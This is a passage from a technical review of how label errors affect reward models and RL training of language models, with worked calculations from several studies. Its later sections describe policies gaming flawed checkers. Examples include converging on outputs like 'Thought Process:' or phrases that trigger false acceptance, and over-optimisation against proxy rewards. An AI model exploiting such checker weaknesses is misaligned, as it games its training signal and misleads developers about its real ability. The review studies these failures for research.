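A larger label budget could cause such a fall if the annotator itself overrates the feature. A budget of 1,000 comparisons covers 2,000 outputs. Only about two of these have the feature, so the reward model may not learn much from them. A budget of 100,000 covers about 200 such outputs, enough for the model to learn the annotator's mistake. The larger budget would probably still help with best-of-16, because it makes the other scores more accurate, but it could do more harm than good with best-of-1,000.

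Smaller errors can also make the true reward fall if their size depends on the quality of the output. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean. The scores of the other, middling outputs have normally distributed errors with mean zero and variance 4, so the score is unbiased at every level of quality. Keeping only outputs that score at least 1 (37% of them) gives an average true reward of 0.74, but keeping only those that score at least 3 (5%) gives 0.34, because most outputs that pass the higher threshold are middling ones with large positive errors.

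As selection becomes even stricter, the average true reward slowly recovers. Kwa and colleagues say it approaches zero, but with normal errors it should approach 1, because the best of the middling outputs are by far the most likely to pass an extreme threshold. In either case, the average stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent of quality.

Kwa and colleagues think a dependence between error and true reward explains the falls Gao and colleagues observed. Gao and colleagues suggest the cause is outputs unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better across the whole labelled range, the proxy may learn to reward length. The policy then writes answers far longer than any the annotator has seen, and the extra length stops improving them.

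If all the labels describe outputs of the starting policy, adding more extends the labelled range only slowly. Suppose a feature such as length follows a normal distribution. The most extreme of 1,000 outputs lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the most extreme of 100,000 about 4.4. Shifting the policy's mean by δ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats from the starting policy. At 5 nats, the typical output can be about as extreme as the most extreme of 1,000 labelled outputs, and at 10 nats it can be slightly beyond the most extreme of 100,000.

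### Annotator noise in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, tested whether random label errors make over-optimisation worse. They were building a cheap simulation of human feedback and wanted to know which features of human annotators it had to reproduce. Their starting policy was LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, which they had first fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. They collected comparisons of its outputs on another 10,000 instructions and trained policies on labels from three sources:

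- paid crowdworkers
- a pool of 13 simulated annotators, which combined three OpenAI models with different prompts, and whose answers the researchers flipped 25% of the time
- GPT-4 with a single prompt and no added randomness in its answers

With the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, the policies' win rates against Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued, but they did not fall with the single GPT-4 prompt. The GPT-4 results also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, in strong disagreement with the results from human labels.

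Dubois and colleagues estimated the random and systematic parts of each annotator's errors separately. They estimated the random part by measuring how often one label disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source, and the systematic part by comparing the majority of four simulated labels with the majority of four human ones.

| Annotator | Disagreement with itself | Disagreement with the human majority | Did the win rate fall? |
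|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 0 by definition | Yes |
| Pool with 25% flips | 0.43 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool without flips | 0.26 | 0.38 | No |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 0.33 | No |

The simulated annotators' majority votes disagreed with people at similar rates, but the annotators varied greatly in consistency. Comparing them therefore mainly tests the effect of random error, and the win rate fell only with the noisiest labels. In a further test with best-of-N sampling, Dubois and colleagues tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. Over-optimisation first appeared at 25% and grew roughly with the flip rate.

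This threshold probably depends on the label budget. By the earlier calculation, labels with 25% random flips carry about a quarter as much information as clean labels, so 40,000 noisy comparisons might have worked about as well as 10,000 clean ones. Dubois and colleagues did not vary the budget, so their experiment doesn't show whether more labels would have prevented the fall. The threshold may also depend on how hard the developer optimises, since a flip rate of 17.5% could still cause a fall at a larger N.

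The GPT-4 results are also limited because the same GPT-4 annotator supplied the labels and judged the resulting policies. If a policy had learned to produce outputs that GPT-4 rates highly but people dislike, its win rate would still have risen.

As an independent check, Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge the policies. The starting policy won 44% of comparisons against Davinci003. After PPO training, the win rate was 43% with the noisy pool's labels, 50% with GPT-4's labels and 55% with human labels. The standard error of the human win rates is about 1.7 percentage points where they report it, so the noisy labels made no clear difference, while GPT-4's consistent labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did. People judged only one checkpoint of each policy trained on simulated labels, after 40 PPO steps for the noisy pool and 30 for GPT-4, so longer training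 on GPT-4's labels might still have lowered the human win rate.

Even the human judgements may include systematic errors. The crowdworkers preferred the longer output 62% of the time, and the simulated pool did so 64% of the time. After 40 steps of PPO on human labels, the average output grew from 278 to 683 characters. Some of the added length may have been useful, but judges who prefer long answers can't tell how much.

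A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), supports the finding that random label errors do harm. Adding 15% label noise to the training data of its proxy reward models lowered the gold reward for every algorithm tested. A flip rate below 25% can therefore reduce the true reward, although this doesn't show that it would have done so in AlpacaFarm's set-up.

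### A scaling law for labels and KL divergence

Gao and colleagues left open how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes an answer. In its model, there is a large universe of possible responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, so a larger p means that labels from one prompt are more useful for others. The developer collects M comparisons without knowing in advance which responses are good, and the policy can move at most K nats from a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

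σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K limits the gain however good the labels are. For any t > 0, a standard inequality about KL divergence limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). A policy that stays close to its starting point therefore can't concentrate on the rare, excellent responses.

The limit set by M applies however far the policy moves. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing another response gives an average reward. The policy can't do better than the best labelled response that suits the prompt, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The 1 in the formula accounts for choosing an unlabelled response.

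For σ = 1, the limit from the labels rises from 3.9 at pM = 1,000 to 4.5 at 10,000 and 4.9 at 100,000, so a hundredfold increase in labels raises the limit by only about a quarter. A tenfold increase supports roughly log 10, or 2.3, more nats of KL divergence. If K is much smaller than log(pM), the developer isn't making full use of the labels, and if K is much larger, the labels can't guide the extra optimisation.

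The same upper limit applies when labels are random and follow the Bradley–Terry formula. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, the researchers choose about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. With M = 300,000 comparisons, there are about 775 responses, each compared 774 times. Scoring each response by its share of wins averages out the random errors. In a dataset with only one comparison per response, errors can average out only through features that responses share.

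This theory explains why gains slow down, but not why they reverse. In the construction that comes close to the limit, the proxy is the expected true reward given the labels, so its average is correct even for the responses that the policy selects. Moving further than the labels justify therefore brings no benefit but does no harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes its set-up as close to one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) that does allow for harm. The latter paper establishes conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective produces catastrophic outcomes. Under these conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still yields valuable results.

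To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to give 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset had 600 comparisons from two prompts, and the largest had 300,000 from all 1,000. Each proxy made one pass over its data. The researchers then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and selected among them by best-of-N or by tilting, the reweighting that gives the ideal KL-penalised policy. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any strength of selection.

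For the smallest proxy with best-of-N and error-free labels, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, one based on √M 80.3%, and a straight line in M 57.1%. The evidence that the peak grows very slowly with M is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the √(log M) form. For the two larger proxies, however, √(log M) fit significantly better than log M when the labels contained no errors.

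In another set of runs, the researchers drew each label at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The curve still explained 95–96% of the variation, although log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The researchers suggest that the fit was looser because random errors need more data to average out. A good fit shows only that the gains follow a similar pattern as the budget grows, so noisy labels could still lower the gain at every budget. The errors were also relatively mild for their number, because they fell mostly on pairs of responses with similar gold scores.

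If the law holds, slow gains are easy to mistake for a plateau. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) rises from 2.53 to 3.55. Going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 accounts for 41% of that increase, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 accounts for 33%. Doubling the budget from 10,000 to 20,000 accounts for only 11%, which random differences between training runs could easily hide. Finding no improvement after doubling the labels is therefore not enough to show that the reward model has begun to overfit to annotator errors.

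The experiment adds labels by adding prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the greater variety of prompts. A developer who collected more comparisons on the same prompts, or repeat labels on the same pairs, might see smaller gains.

The law also provides little information about systematic errors, because the gold model both supplied the labels and scored the results. In the Gaussian annotator model, a developer who selected on the annotator's long-run ratings would get 82% of the true gain possible with an error-free annotator. More labels would then raise the true reward at the same slow rate from a lower level, and the gap between proxy and true reward would also grow. This assumes the fixed errors are independent of quality and have no heavy tails. If the extra labels instead trained the reward model to overrate a rare feature, the true reward could fall.

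The researchers also did not train a policy. Best-of-N and tilting only choose among responses generated by the starting policy, while reinforcement learning can produce responses that the starting policy would almost never generate. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other. The law also describes an average gain, not the variance in returns.

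## Experiments that vary the number or accuracy of automatic labels

Several other studies varied the number or accuracy of labels and then trained a policy or tested the reward model. Most of them date from 2024, when automatic annotators were much weaker than they are now. Extra labels usually helped or made little difference, and the harm from wrong labels depended heavily on how they were used in training.

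### More labels from one annotator

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* describes ONI, a system that trains a policy to play NetHack, a dungeon game that reports many events in text messages. While the policy plays, the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B labels messages as helpful or unhelpful. The policy earns a bonus for messages labeled helpful, on top of the game's own reward. Running on one A100 graphics processor, LLaMA labels about 810,000 messages during a run of two billion game steps, or roughly one message for every 2,500 steps.

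Running ONI's annotator on four V100 GPUs instead of one produced many more labels but did not significantly change performance on two tasks. The number of game steps and the training method stayed the same. The researchers suggest that many of the labels were redundant. The two versions of ONI that label single messages never label the same one twice, so their extra labels covered additional messages, many of which may have resembled earlier ones.

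The researchers also tried keeping only 10% or 1% of the labels. One version of ONI looks up each message in a table and gives no bonus if the message has no label. Its performance fell sharply with 1% of the labels. Another version trains a classifier, which can classify new messages by their similarity to labelled ones, and it did about as well with 1% of the labels as with all of them. At the A100's labelling rate, 1% would be about 8,000 labels. The main results use five random seeds, but the paper doesn't give the number of seeds for these tests.

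This plateau is weak evidence of overfitting to annotator errors, because performance didn't fall as labels were added. The tasks take place early in the game, where the same messages come up often, so a small sample may cover most of the messages that matter. Motif, the earlier method on which ONI builds, performed about equally well on two tasks whether its labels came from a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters or one with 70 billion, with five seeds each.

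ONI also limits what the policy can gain from a wrong label. It divides the bonus for a message by the cube of the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. If the annotator wrongly labels a message as helpful, the policy gets the full bonus the first time the message appears, an eighth of it the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. Even if it repeated forever, the total would be about 1.2 times the full bonus. A system without this limit might be more sensitive to the same labels.

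In a third version of ONI, the annotator compares pairs of messages. The policy learned when the researchers kept duplicates in the pool of messages, but failed to learn when they removed them and the pool levelled off at about 70,000. They suspect that removing duplicates left too few comparisons involving common messages, such as the blank message that appears when nothing happens. In a pool of 70,000 different messages, each message appears in only about one random pair in 35,000, however often the policy sees it.

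*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* varies the number of labels more directly, changing only the number per batch. The annotator was Ovis2, a 16-billion-parameter vision-language model, and the policies controlled a simulated robot arm in four tasks. The researchers report five training runs per setting. In all four tasks, five labels per batch did worst, and the larger numbers of labels did about equally well.

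On two of these tasks, the annotator was no better than chance. In a test on 10,000 ordered pairs of images per task, it was right on 47.7% of pairs for opening a drawer and 48.5% for opening a door. Always choosing the second image would have scored 49.5%. Extra labels of this quality can hardly have taught the reward model much about the task, yet five labels per batch gave worse results than ten.

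A possible explanation is that the extra labels cancelled one another out. Ovis2 chose the second image in 93% of the drawer pairs, but training put the images in random order, so this bias favoured each image equally often. Many such labels on similar pairs push the learned scores together, whereas a few leave chance differences between them. The researchers didn't test this explanation. They also measured label accuracy on images from skilled policies, so the labels may have been more accurate on the images that the learning policies produced.

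### More comparisons for language models

For language models, Sun and colleagues varied the number and accuracy of labels separately, using gold reward models as simulated annotators. They trained reward models on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 comparisons, and judged each one by the gold score of the response it scored highest among 500 candidates. The tests covered six language models, two prompt datasets and five random seeds. The simulated annotator chose the better response with probability σ(β · gap), where the gap is the difference in gold score between the two responses. They kept β at 1 when they varied the number of labels.

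Sun and colleagues compared the usual Bradley–Terry model with a simpler classifier, which takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. The classifiers did better with the same number of labels and improved more consistently as the number grew. The benefit of adding labels can therefore depend on the training objective, even if the annotator stays the same.

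The tests of accuracy used a fixed 40,000 comparisons and varied the error rate from 5% to 38%. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors became more common. The classifier ignores which response the winner or loser was compared with, so it treats a win over a strong response like a win over a weak one. That probably wastes information when labels are accurate. All the errors in these tests were random and fell mostly on close pairs, so the results don't show which method works better when an annotator repeats its mistakes.

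Sun and colleagues also got more accurate labels from the same simulated annotator by having it compare responses to different prompts. Suppose that gold scores vary around each prompt's average with variance 1, and that the averages also have variance 1. The difference between two responses' scores then has variance 2 if they answer the same prompt and 4 if they answer different ones. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed and β = 1, the annotator is right on 67.5% of same-prompt pairs and 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs.

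With 40,000 labels, cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models. They helped most when the responses to a single prompt were similar in quality, and made little difference when those responses varied widely. But the simulated annotator had gold scores that put every response on one scale, and it may be much harder for a language model to judge whether a decent poem is better than a flawed proof. Some of what the reward model learns from these comparisons also doesn't help the policy, because the policy controls its response but not its prompt.

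*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) studied four public preference datasets, each with 30,000 to 200,000 comparisons. In one of them, UltraFeedback, models generated both the responses and the rankings. The researchers trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of different sizes. They measured accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a collection of tests of chat, reasoning and safety.

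Doubling the number of labels brought modest gains on held-out comparisons, and the gains were smaller for larger reward models. SafeRLHF had the largest gains on average, at 2.4–4.7% per doubling. On RewardBench, larger samples often didn't improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it. In one case, 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

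A reward model could show this pattern because it had learned its annotators' systematic errors, which held-out labels from the same dataset share but an independent benchmark doesn't. But a reward model that trains on more conversations of one kind may also become more specialised in them, even if every label is right. Shen and colleagues did not separate these causes or train policies on the reward models.

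### The same number of labels, but more of them wrong

Shen and colleagues also reversed some of the labels at random without changing the number of comparisons. They describe the reward models as robust until 30–40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% reversed, the models kept 79–95% of their best accuracy on held-out comparisons, depending on the dataset and model. On UltraFeedback, they kept 93–95%.

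These percentages understate the damage because random guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, guessing would retain 71% of that accuracy. The model's advantage over chance would fall from 20 percentage points to about 17 at the top of the reported range and to 5 at the bottom.

The predicted probabilities changed more clearly than the accuracy. As the share of wrong labels grew, the probability the reward model gave the better response moved towards 0.5. This fits the earlier flip calculation, in which a flip rate of 30% limits the fitted probability to 70%. The reward models also became less overconfident. On UltraFeedback, the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% reversed. The scores moved closer together, which reduces how far a policy moves under a fixed KL penalty, and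 a developer who watched only accuracy could miss this.

Agreement with human labels can also be a poor guide to how well a policy will perform. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared the most common synthetic labelling strategy with crowdsourced human labels for training policies to make simulated bodies stand, walk and run. Synthetic labels that didn't agree strongly with the human ones could still produce similar policies. Human labels led to better performance early in training, but synthetic labels led to better performance at the end.

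Metcalf and colleagues also tried training only on examples where the human annotators largely agreed, but this didn't meaningfully improve the policies. One likely reason is that people disagree most about sequences of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm. Filtering also leaves fewer labels, which may have offset any gain in accuracy.

### False rewards and missing rewards

An overall error rate combines rewards for failure with missing rewards for success. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, argue that rewards for failure are worse. They studied agents that follow written instructions in three game-like environments whose built-in reward comes only from reaching a goal. A vision-language model supplied extra rewards by measuring how similar the agent's recent behaviour was to the instruction.

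These similarity scores were often wrong. They stayed high when the researchers negated the instruction or put its steps in a different order from the agent's actions. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. Agents trained on the two similarity rewards scored 41% and 49% lower on average than agents that received a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations.

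To compare the effects of missing and false rewards, Huang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model with a program that was given the correct subgoals. In one version, the program left out the rewards for x% of the subgoals. In the other, it rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at locations that covered x% of the map. The false rewards reduced the final score more than the missing rewards did.

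The two versions didn't contain equal amounts of error, though. For example, if a map has 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals worth 1 point each, then at x = 10% the first version removes one reward worth 1 point. The second adds 100 false rewards worth 10 points in total, as much as all the subgoals. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can seriously mislead an agent, but it doesn't show that one false reward does more harm than one missing reward of the same size.

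Huang and colleagues also argue theoretically that if the extra rewards never overestimate how promising a situation is, there is a useful upper limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one. Missing rewards leave this limit in place, but a false reward can raise it, though the policy won't necessarily do worse as a result.

Their remedy reduces false rewards but also misses more correct ones. The agent gets a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity score exceeds a high threshold. In Minigrid, a navigation task, this raised the scores of the two reward models from 12.4 to 31.2 and from 19.4 to 29.7. Reducing the reward for instructions that the model often reports as complete raised them further, to 37.5 and 33.6. In Crafter, a survival game, the full method lowered the scores from 9.4 to 8.0 and from 10.8 to 9.4, so reducing false rewards does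 not always make up for losing correct ones.

### Labels that guide the policy without changing its goal

Potential-based reward shaping uses the learned score in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent keeps its original reward for success. The learned score becomes a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising state s is. Each step from state s to state s′ then earns an additional

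γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After discounting, they cancel, and the total is

γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The method sets the potential of the final state to zero, so the total is −Φ(first state) whatever the agent does in between. All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

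This protects against a wrong label. Suppose that γ = 1 and that the potentials are 0.2 for the starting room, 0.8 for a useless side room and 0.1 for the room with the goal. An agent that visits the side room gains 0.6, loses 0.7 on moving to the goal room and loses 0.1 when the episode ends. An agent that goes straight to the goal room loses 0.1 on arriving and another 0.1 when the episode ends. Both agents total −0.2, plus any reward for success. If the potentials themselves were the rewards, an agent could collect 0.8 at every step by staying in the side room.

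*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* compares this method with RL-VLM-F, which uses the learned score directly as a reward. To make the comparison fair, the researchers added the reward for success to RL-VLM-F's score. The table shows the results on five tasks, with five runs per method. Ovis2 labelled the images for the first two tasks, and Qwen3-VL (8 billion parameters) labelled them for the other three.

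| Task | Label accuracy | Score used directly as a reward | Score used as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button press | 59.4% | Interfered with learning | Sped up learning |
| Window open | 54.7% | Sped up learning | Sped up learning |
| Microwave | 75.3% | Sped up learning | Sped up learning |
| Top burner | 70.2% | Interfered with learning | Sped up learning |
| Light switch | 60.4% | Interfered with learning | Sped up learning |

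Label accuracy didn't predict whether the direct reward would do harm. The direct reward helped on the window task, where the labels were barely better than chance, but interfered on the burner task, where 70% were right. Accuracy doesn't show which states the reward model overrates or whether the policy can exploit them.

The researchers also controlled accuracy directly on the door-opening task. They replaced the vision-language model with a program that had access to the correct distances, reversed a fixed share of its labels, and trained 20 policies at each accuracy level. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning. When accuracy was below 50%, policies tended to do worse early in training than policies trained without shaping, because the potential encouraged them to avoid the goal. They still learned the task, even when every label was wrong.

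All the shaped policies eventually did better than policies trained only on the success reward. The researchers suggest that even a wrong potential may encourage the agent to explore more efficiently. Clear improvements in learning speed began at an accuracy of 60%.

The guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not find. A misleading potential can still make success so hard to discover that the agent never learns from it. The method also requires a separate, correct reward for success. For an open-ended task such as writing a good summary, the learned score is often the only reward available, so the method can't be used.

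### More votes on the same comparison

A developer can also use labels during policy training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, used a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before choosing the better of two responses. This model had learned from 40,500 comparisons labelled by people. During GRPO training, it acted as an automatic annotator by comparing new responses from the policy.

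Wang and colleagues turned these comparisons into rewards in two ways. The first compares the policy's responses to a prompt with one another and rewards each in proportion to its number of wins. The second compares each response with a set of anchors, which are responses from a fixed reference policy. Both methods can use the majority of several votes on the same comparison.

Using eight votes instead of one raised the score in 38 of the 40 main comparisons, usually by 1 or 2 points. These comparisons covered two sizes of reward model, both kinds of competition, policies with and without written reasoning, and five benchmarks. When responses competed with one another, the eight-vote version also removed contradictions such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so some of the gain there may come from that step.

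These results contrast with the earlier test by Lee and colleagues, in which averaging several written rationales lowered agreement with people. The newer annotator had been trained on human explanations of preferences, and its mistakes apparently varied enough between attempts for a majority vote to remove some of them. More votes improved performance further, but by smaller amounts.

More anchors also helped at first. Eight or 16 were enough for substantial gains, but with 256 the policy's performance levelled off or fell slightly. With 16 responses per prompt, 8 anchors require 128 comparisons and 256 anchors require 4,096, even with one vote per comparison.

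The gains may have stopped because adding anchors had already removed most of the random error in a response's share of wins. If a response has a 50% chance of beating a randomly chosen anchor, and the outcomes are independent, the standard deviation of that share is 0.5/√n for n anchors, or 0.18 with 8 anchors and 0.03 with 256. Wang and colleagues suspect that a large set of anchors also contains many similar responses, which add little information.

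Redundant anchors would explain a plateau more easily than a drop. The slight drop might be due to chance. Systematic errors may also have become more influential as the random ones averaged out, because GRPO rescales the remaining differences within each group, but the experiment didn't test this. The extra comparisons weren't used to train the reward model, so the result doesn't show how training on more labels would affect a learned reward.

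### Whether variance rises with the label budget

None of these studies increases only the number of labels from a single automatic annotator and reports the effect on reward spread, estimation variance or return variance. They therefore provide no direct evidence on whether any of the three rises with more labels.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* compares 5 to 40 labels per batch, which is nearly the right design, but it analyzes average performance and learning speed. Shen and colleagues measured probabilities related to reward spread, but these changed with the share of wrong labels, not with the number of labels. In *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, performance tended to become less variable with more labels under one set-up, but those labels corrected the policy's actions, so the result provides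 little evidence about learned rewards.

Five runs per setting would be enough to detect only very large changes in return variance. If returns are normally distributed, one sample variance must be about 6.4 times the other for the difference to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 20 runs per setting, the ratio must be about 2.2. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the variance would require just over 50 runs per setting.

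Return variance can also rise because the labels improve learning. On several of the robot tasks, policies trained only on the success reward either found the goal by chance and quickly learned the task, or never found it and received no reward. Suppose a run's return is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The variance between runs is then p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. If extra labels raise p from 10% to 50%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25, although the average return is five times as high. If they raise p further to 90%, the variance falls back to 0.09.

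## Wrong labels used directly as rewards

In mathematics and programming, developers often train a policy without a reward model. The policy generates a group of responses to a problem, and a checker compares each final answer with an answer key or runs each program against a set of tests. The reward is 1 if the checker marks the response right and 0 if it marks it wrong. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it usually uses GRPO.

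When labels are used directly as rewards, there is no reward model to average errors across similar items before they reach the policy. With 16 responses per problem and three passes over the data, one wrong answer key affects 48 rewards, always in favour of the same wrong answer. The policy can memorise the wrong answers, or it can learn the right method from correctly keyed problems and apply it to the miskeyed ones, which has the effect of averaging.

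Averaging can work well when the wrong labels are spread across many classes. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Exploitation*, trained a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to recognise 37 breeds of pet, and replaced some of the labels with a different breed chosen at random. Accuracy was 59.2% before training and 70.7% after training on correct labels. It was still 68.5% with half the labels wrong and 64.7% with 80% wrong. Even with 80% wrong, a fifth of the photographs of each breed have the correct label and only about 2% have any particular wrong one, so the correct label is still the most common. With every label wrong, accuracy fell to 54.7%.

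### A checker that errs in both directions

Suppose that a checker accepts wrong responses at rate a and rejects right ones at rate c. A right response then has an expected reward of 1 − c and a wrong one an expected reward of a. The difference is

(1 − c) − a = 1 − a − c

so right responses earn more on average as long as a + c is below 1. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.3, for example, the expected rewards are 0.7 and 0.2. If both rates equal e, the difference is 1 − 2e, as with the random flips in comparisons.

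Many checkers meet this condition easily. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one study, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and accepted no wrong ones, so a + c was about 0.10. A language model used as a checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so a + c was about 0.50.

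*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) calculates how fast a simplified policy learns under GRPO when some rewards are wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the gap in average reward between right and wrong responses becomes (1 − a − c)/σ, where a is the fraction of wrong responses accepted and c is the fraction of right responses rejected. Errors of a = 0.2 and c = 0.3 reduce the gap from 2 to 1 if the policy is right half the time, and from 4.6 to 1.1 if it is right 95% of the time. Without errors, σ shrinks as the policy improves, which strengthens the signal from the few remaining mistakes, but false rejections keep σ large.

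The model predicts that accuracy rises if a + c is below 1, drifts if it equals 1 and falls if it is above 1. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they added artificial errors to the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python. In their theory, a policy trained below the boundary eventually becomes as accurate as one trained with a perfect checker. But real training stops earlier, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors also lower final accuracy under a fixed budget or a KL penalty.

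The mix of errors matters too. Gupta and Joshi report that with 1 − a − c = 0.3, Rad and colleagues' policy scored 14.6 when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8 without errors. One reason, according to the formula, is that if only 15% of responses are right, the normalised gap is 0.7 when all the errors are false acceptances and 1.4 when they are all false rejections.

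Checker errors that are redrawn at random each time a problem is used do limited harm at moderate rates. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed all the test results for its group of responses with a fixed probability. The average score stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training at error rates up to 20% and was 2 points lower at 30%, but it dropped substantially at error rates of 40% and above. The estimates are imprecise. At a 20% error rate, the 95% interval for the difference from clean training ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

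Reversing the labels of individual responses appeared to do more damage than reversing those of whole groups. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with group reversals, although only two runs used individual reversals. When 10% of groups are reversed, every normalised score in those groups changes sign, so the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its normal size. Reversing one response distorts the comparison within its group. If one response in eight is right and the checker wrongly accepts a second, half of the positive reinforcement goes to a wrong response.

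A wrong answer key violates the condition a + c < 1 for its own problem. The checker rejects every right response, so c = 1, and a is the share of wrong responses that match the key. If the policy ever gives the keyed answer, a + c exceeds 1, and wrong responses earn more reward on average than right ones. Averaging a + c over the whole dataset hides this reversal, and the policy can overcome it only by generalising from other problems.

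If no response in a group matches the wrong label, every reward is 0 and GRPO makes no update. The most harmful wrong labels are therefore answers that the policy already tends to give. In tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, *DE-Venus* (2026) separates these "active" wrong labels from "inactive" ones, which the policy rarely produces. With 90% active wrong labels, accuracy fell sharply.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

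The condition on a + c also does not protect against false acceptances that the policy can cause. Suppose a checker accepts any response that starts with a certain phrase but otherwise rejects 10% of right answers, and 1% of responses start with the phrase. The overall false acceptance rate is at most about 1%, but a response with the phrase always earns 1, while a right answer without it earns 0.9 on average. Training therefore makes the phrase more common. Once every response starts with it, a = 1 and the reward no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

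*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tests such patterns on arithmetic problems and finds that they matter more than the overall error rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker accepted any response containing "python", and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly". The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because correct answers earned the reward nearly every time.

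Real checkers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a language model used as a checker tended to accept typical openings of a worked solution, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Systematic false rejections are less dangerous because they don't reward wrong responses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* reports that their effects are similar to those of random noise.

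### Two studies of wrong answer keys

Two papers appear to disagree about the harm from wrong labels. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) finds no safe proportion of wrong labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in most settings, training with up to 30% wrong labels gives results close to those of training with clean labels.

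| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Mathematics, database queries | Mathematics, science, graph puzzles |
| Models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B for mathematics, five larger models for queries | Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Wrong keys in mathematics | Wrong answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Each model's most frequent wrong answer in 96 attempts |
| Check that the keys were wrong | Rules, GPT-5 models and inspection by hand | Rules only |
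| Mathematics problems | 12,769 | 2,048 |
| Passes over the data | 3 | About 15 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL coefficient | 0 | 0.001 |

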